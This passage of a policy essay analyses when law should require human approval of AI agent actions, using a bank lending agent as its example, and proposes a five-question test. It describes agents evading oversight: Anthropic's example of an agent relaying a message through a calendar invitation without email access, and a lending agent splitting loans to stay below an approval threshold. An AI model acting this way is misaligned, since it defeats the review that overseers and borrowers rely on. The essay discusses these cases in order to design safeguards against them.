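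In the May 2026 version of its framework, Singapore's IMDA lists four kinds of action for which companies should consider human approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as an agent opening a database outside its work), and actions on which the user has asked to be consulted. High-stakes actions include final decisions in fields such as healthcare and anything that may trigger liability.

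IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates later obligations, as a contract or sale does. Read literally, these examples would require approval for every email in which the bank's agent asks for a payslip. But a mistaken request wastes a few minutes of the applicant's time, so irreversibility is a poor trigger for approval unless the law also considers the harm.

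Anthropic (2026) proposes a narrower list in a submission to NIST, the US standards institute. The company argues that much of an agent's benefit disappears if a person approves every action. It proposes that agents flag actions that are "difficult or impossible to undo", such as deleting a live database, deleting files in bulk or messaging a large distribution list. A message to one applicant would not resemble these examples, even if it refused them a loan. Anthropic acknowledges that an action's importance often depends on context the model lacks. The bank's agent may have no record that an applicant will lose a flat on Friday without the loan, so the law should not let the agent decide when to ask a person.

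NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on agent security. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta favoured more human oversight for more consequential actions. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million contract renewal without a checkpoint. Microsoft took a similar position in its submission. Some of these companies would benefit from checkpoints that run on their own products.

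Trade associations asked NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt this would make much difference, because courts may treat a published standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it.

Cybersecurity agencies take a similar approach. On 1 May 2026, the US agency CISA (2026) published guidance on AI agents jointly with the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the guidance recommends human review or approval for high-impact actions where mistakes would have serious consequences.

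The researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 would also base the need for a human decision on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, but proving this takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one payout in 1,000 is bad, a bank would need someone to check about 3,000 consecutive payouts properly and find them all sound. Reliability also doesn't justify relaxing a rule meant to give the borrower a hearing.

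China's May 2026 policy on agents distinguishes decisions that only users may make, those that agents may make with a user's authorisation, and those that agents may make autonomously, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026). Geopolitechs adds that users must always keep the right to know and the final say. But in lending the user is the bank, so these protections keep the bank in charge of its agent without helping an applicant whom the agent refuses.

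Two companies in IMDA's case studies already sort their agents' work this way. Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to security and permissions.

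The Singaporean bank OCBC uses an agent to draft memos on the source of private-banking clients' wealth, but gives it no decision authority. People check the agent's reading of the income documents as well as the final memo, so they can correct a misread figure before it affects the rest of the analysis.

### Five questions

A legislator must also consider whether an action affects a particular person and whether a reviewer could recognise a mistake. The test below combines these points with the proposals.

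| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the decision seriously affect an identifiable person? | Existing law, including Article 22 of the GDPR and newer laws on work, healthcare and credit |
| 2. Can someone undo it, at what cost and how fast? | Proposals, including those of IMDA, Anthropic and Dayos |
| 3. Can a competent person judge it from independent evidence in the time available? | Partly law: the EU AI Act requires competent overseers, and data protection guidelines expect reviewers to consider all relevant data. The need for evidence from outside the agent is an inference from experiments and banking failures |
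| 4. Is the volume low enough for that? | Mostly inference, from staffing arithmetic and the evidence on fatigue |
| 5. Does it widen the agent's own authority? | Proposals, including advice from Spain's data protection authority and Dayos's practice |

The second question depends on timing. A decision is reversible in practice only if someone can notice the mistake and correct it before the harm occurs. If a refused applicant will lose a flat in a week, a review that takes three weeks comes too late, but one that takes two days can still correct the refusal in time. A legal deadline for reviews can therefore make an irreversible decision reversible.

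How the test combines the answers is also an inference. If a decision seriously affects someone, that person should at least be able to request a review. If the harm would come before a review could correct it, and the answers to questions 3 and 4 are both yes, a person should make or approve the decision beforehand. If either answer is no, the law should instead require a limit, a delay or an automated check, or keep the agent out of the task. A change that widens the agent's authority needs prior approval even if it harms nobody at the time.

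A reserved decision suits cases where the affected person should have a hearing, because the officer has to listen before forming a view. Prior approval is enough when the officer only needs to compare a proposal with the documents. Certification suits a single fact, such as the borrower's income.

### The test applied to the lending agent

The second column summarises the main rules from the jurisdictions covered so far. The last two columns are judgements based on the available evidence, most of which does not come from lending.

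| Decision point | What the law requires now | What a person could realistically catch | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for documents | No approval, though endless requests may amount to a refusal under the GDPR | Requests for documents that the applicant cannot have, if someone looks at stalled files | Supervision of stalled applications; nothing for each request |
| 2. Compute a score | Human oversight under the EU AI Act from December 2027, for individuals; Article 22 may apply if the score settles the outcome | Wrong inputs, such as a bonus counted as salary, but rarely a wrong prediction | Supervision, with sampled inputs; the rules for refusals if a cut-off decides |
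| 3. Refuse a loan | EU: a real human decision, or an exception with safeguards. UK: review on request for most loans | Factual errors, if the officer opens the documents | Review on request for small loans; a reserved decision where a home or livelihood depends on the loan |
| 4. Approve more than €100,000 | Often nothing; two votes at many smaller German banks unless the loan is low-risk | Misread income, missing debts, an implausible purpose | Prior approval, based on the original documents |
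| 5. Sign the contract | Often nothing; one or two signatories for some documents and companies | A mismatch with the approved terms, which software can also find | Certification of one fact, such as income; otherwise nothing beyond existing signature rules |
| 6. Pay out | Checks before payment under German banking rules, but not necessarily by a person | Suspicious circumstances, such as a last-minute change of account | Automated checks and limits; prior approval for large or unusual payouts |
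| 7. Terminate a loan | EU: a real human decision, or an exception that is hard to use here. UK: review on request for most loans | A payment credited to the wrong account, or an agreed payment break | Reserved decision, after notice and a hearing |
| 8. Widen permissions or pass work on | No express duty to use a person, but the board must supervise | A mismatch between the task and the access requested | Prior approval by a named person, with an expiry date |

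Whether points 3 and 6 should require a person depends on the size and circumstances of the loan, so a statute that treated all refusals or all payouts alike would require too much review in some cases and too little in others.

### Mass refusals of small loans

Suppose the same lender refuses 20,000 applications a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, and the loans are for about €800. As before, an officer spends half an hour on an ordinary file and an hour on a requested review, and 2 per cent of applicants ask for a review after a standard refusal letter. Assume that an officer who studies a file corrects 60 per cent of the wrong refusals.

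The lender could instead send a letter that states the income and debts it used. An applicant who earns €2,100 a month would then notice that the agent had recorded €1,200. Assume this raises the request rate to 20 per cent among wrongly refused applicants and leaves it at 2 per cent among the others. The lender could also have a second automated system reread the original documents and send 2,000 doubtful files to an officer before it refuses anyone. Assume half the errors are in those files.

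| Arrangement | Officer hours per year | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Officer studies every file | 10,000 | 600 |
| Review on request, standard letter | 400 | 12 |
| Review on request, letter with figures | 580 | 120 |
| The same, plus 2,000 flagged files | 1,520 | 384 |

The last arrangement corrects 64 per cent as many errors as a full review, in 15 per cent of the time. This result depends on the invented response rates. If the letter with figures drew responses from only 5 per cent of wrongly refused applicants, that letter alone would lead to 30 corrections. A regulator should therefore test different letters before relying on them.

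These numbers support letting the agent refuse small loans, as long as it is required to state the figures it used. But even a small loan may be important to the applicant, who might need €800 to repair the car she drives to work. A review on request within two working days would often meet that concern. Some wrongly refused applicants won't ask for one, perhaps because they read the language poorly or expect to lose, so the lender should also check a random sample of refusals.

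In the EU, the lender would still need an exception from Article 22 for this arrangement.

### Fast payments

In the euro area, an instant payment must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the bank's payment system receiving the order, which leaves no time for supervision after that point. When the bank pays out its own loan, it chooses when to place the order, so an officer can review the payout first. If the agent makes 300 payouts a day and the bank selects the 2 per cent that are largest or most unusual, an officer has six to check, which takes an hour and a half at 15 minutes each.

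The delay can harm a borrower who needs the money the same day, for example to buy a van. The bank can shorten the wait by checking the receiving account while the borrower is still reading the contract. Only a late change of account would then need a new check.

Requiring a person's approval is harder for payments that customers order themselves, because the deadline applies as soon as the bank receives the order. EU law requires banks to check whether the recipient's name matches the account before an instant payment. It also lets customers set a maximum per payment or per day. These automated safeguards suit such payments better than a duty to have a person supervise them. If lawmakers want a person to approve large customer payments, they first have to allow more time.

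### Changes to the agent's permissions

Permission changes are probably rare enough for careful review, so the strongest objection to requiring approval is urgency. If the agent needs wider access overnight, an employee may have to wake up to approve it, but a lending agent's loan can usually wait until morning. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no human supervisor is reachable.

The cybersecurity agencies recommend temporary credentials for sensitive actions, according to Mayer Brown. At the bank, an officer could give the agent access to a borrower's tax records for one application, ending when that case does. A mistaken approval does less damage if it expires. But expiring approvals also create more requests, so the bank should reserve them for access that the agent rarely needs.

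An agent can also extend its reach without any change to its permissions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with no email access that relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Nobody would receive an approval request, because the agent already had access to the calendar. A rule on permission changes therefore needs to be backed by monitoring how the agent uses the access it has.

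Handing work to another agent raises a similar problem. Suppose the lending agent cannot terminate loans but can pass files to a collections agent that can. Anthropic considers it an open question what permissions the second agent should inherit, and warns that fixed rules could lock in designs that later prove unsuitable.

A cautious rule would let the second agent do only what both agents are permitted to do. Here that would prevent the termination but also defeat the purpose of having a specialised collections agent. Alternatively, a named person could approve the route between the two agents once, including which files may pass and what the second agent may do with them. The bank might have a dozen such routes and thousands of handovers, so this would be much less work than approving each handover. Terminations would still need an officer under point 7.

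### How the answers change with the purpose

Someone who cares only about errors can compare the value of a check with its cost:

value of a check = share of cases that are wrong × share of those that the person catches × harm from each

Suppose an officer's time costs €60 an hour, 5 per cent of proposed terminations are wrong, and each wrongful termination would cost the borrower €10,000. An officer who spends an hour on each file and catches 60 per cent of the errors prevents an average of €300 of harm per file, at a cost of €60. If 5 per cent of small refusals are also wrong but each error does only €200 of harm, the same catch rate prevents an average of €6 of harm per file, and a half-hour review costs €30.

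Whether an officer should be required can depend on the software. If an automated check first removed four in five of the wrong terminations, and the officer still caught 60 per cent of the rest, the officer's hour would prevent €60 of harm, which is exactly what it costs. If the check removed more than that, someone who cared only about errors would stop requiring the officer.

Someone who puts accountability first wants each outcome to have a person who could have prevented it and must answer for it. For instant payouts, that is the executive who set the limits. Someone who puts respect first cares most about refusals and terminations, because that is when a borrower may want to be heard.

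| Decision point | Errors only | Accountability first | Respect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refusals (3) | Automated checks and review on request | The same, with an executive certifying the error rate | Reserved decision, or a hearing before the refusal is final |
| Large approvals (4) | Prior approval while tests show that it adds catches | Prior approval by a named officer | None |
| Signing (5) | None | Certification | None |
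| Payouts (6) | Limits, and approval of unusual cases | The same, with an executive certifying the limits | None |
| Terminations (7) | Prior approval while it adds enough catches | Reserved decision by a named officer | Reserved decision after a hearing |
| Permissions (8) | Prior approval | Prior approval by a named person | Prior approval if the change could affect refusals or terminations |

Borrowers may end up paying for the priority given to respect. If the lender refuses one applicant for every loan it grants and spends €30 on a hearing for each refused applicant, it has to recover €30 from each €800 loan, or nearly 4 per cent of the amount. Some people would think that worthwhile, while others would prefer cheaper credit and a quick machine decision. The law could let applicants choose, as long as the choice did not affect their chances of getting a loan.

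Under all three views, a person needs to approve changes to an agent's permissions. Even someone who cares only about respect has reason to want this, because an agent that can widen its own authority could start making decisions the law reserves for people.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

If a person must approve any loan above €100,000, an agent with a target for quick approvals might offer a borrower two loans of €75,000 instead of one of €150,000. It could do this without intending to evade the rule. If the bank adjusts the agent to favour whatever gets loans approved fastest, those adjustments will favour smaller loans.

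Older financial rules have dealt with similar behaviour. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add together those they know one person has made in a day. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. For agents, adding up the amounts is a better model than the criminal offence, because purpose is hard to prove when software chose the amounts.

EU payment rules also use running totals. A bank may skip its usual identity check for an online payment of up to €30, but the exemption lapses after a total of €100 or five payments in a row, depending on which limit the bank applies. A lending law could require approval once the total lent to one borrower over twelve months exceeds €100,000. That total should include loans to connected borrowers, or the agent could lend €75,000 to the baker and €75,000 to her company. It should also include loans made by the bank's other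 agents and other forms of credit, such as overdrafts.

The bank also needs an overall limit on the agent's lending, because a limit on each borrower's total does not stop the agent from making hundreds of bad loans to unrelated people. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company in IMDA's case studies, uses an overall limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole transfer, and hardware blocks any action outside the authorised limits.

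Random checks below the threshold help too. If an officer reviews one small loan in 20, chosen at random, and an agent splits a sum into 50 loans, the officer has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. With two loans the chance is about 10 per cent, so the bank also needs the running total. It should look at the distribution of loan sizes as well. Many loans of €99,000 and few of €101,000 would be a warning sign, although some borrowers may have asked for less to get a faster answer.

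### Approvals that come too late

A person's approval can come before a decision takes legal effect and still be too late to serve as an effective check. Suppose a bank's AI agent tells a borrower on Monday that her loan is "approved, subject to final confirmation", and she pays a deposit on a van before a loan officer opens the file on Thursday. The officer can still refuse, but doing so would break what looks like a promise, so the officer will need a stronger reason than on Monday. The law should therefore require a person's approval before the bank first tells a borrower that she will get the loan.

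Recruitment has the same problem if a manager approves only the final choice. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at both shortlisting and final selection. The shortlisting checkpoint protects rejected candidates only if the recruiter also looks at those the agent left off the list.

### Rules that no available reviewer could meet

A legislator can check in advance whether a duty is feasible:

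cases per day × minutes needed for each ≤ reviewers × minutes each can spend reviewing attentively

If a lender refuses 2,000 applications a day and a proper review takes 30 minutes, it needs 167 officers who each spend 360 minutes a day on reviews. A large bank could hire them, but a small online lender would probably stop offering such loans or have a few employees click through the files. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that a group representing app developers raised a similar concern in comments to NIST, warning that guidance designed for the largest companies could shut out small ones.

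Adding staff does not help when time or knowledge is the constraint. Huang and Zhou compare an agent that has four hours to assess a small-business loan with one that has 60 seconds to help a nurse judge how urgently a patient needs treatment. For the hospital, they recommend a system that errs towards treating patients as urgent, because sending a critically ill patient to the waiting room is much worse than seeing a healthy one too soon. A bank could similarly design its agent to hold a doubtful payout when no officer is available.

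The law should not require a review that is impossible to carry out. If a person could do the whole task properly but could not check the agent's version in time, the task should stay with the person. If a person could do neither, lawmakers have to choose between allowing the automated decision within strict limits and prohibiting it. Requiring someone to approve the decision would obscure that choice and make an employee sign off on something nobody could have checked.
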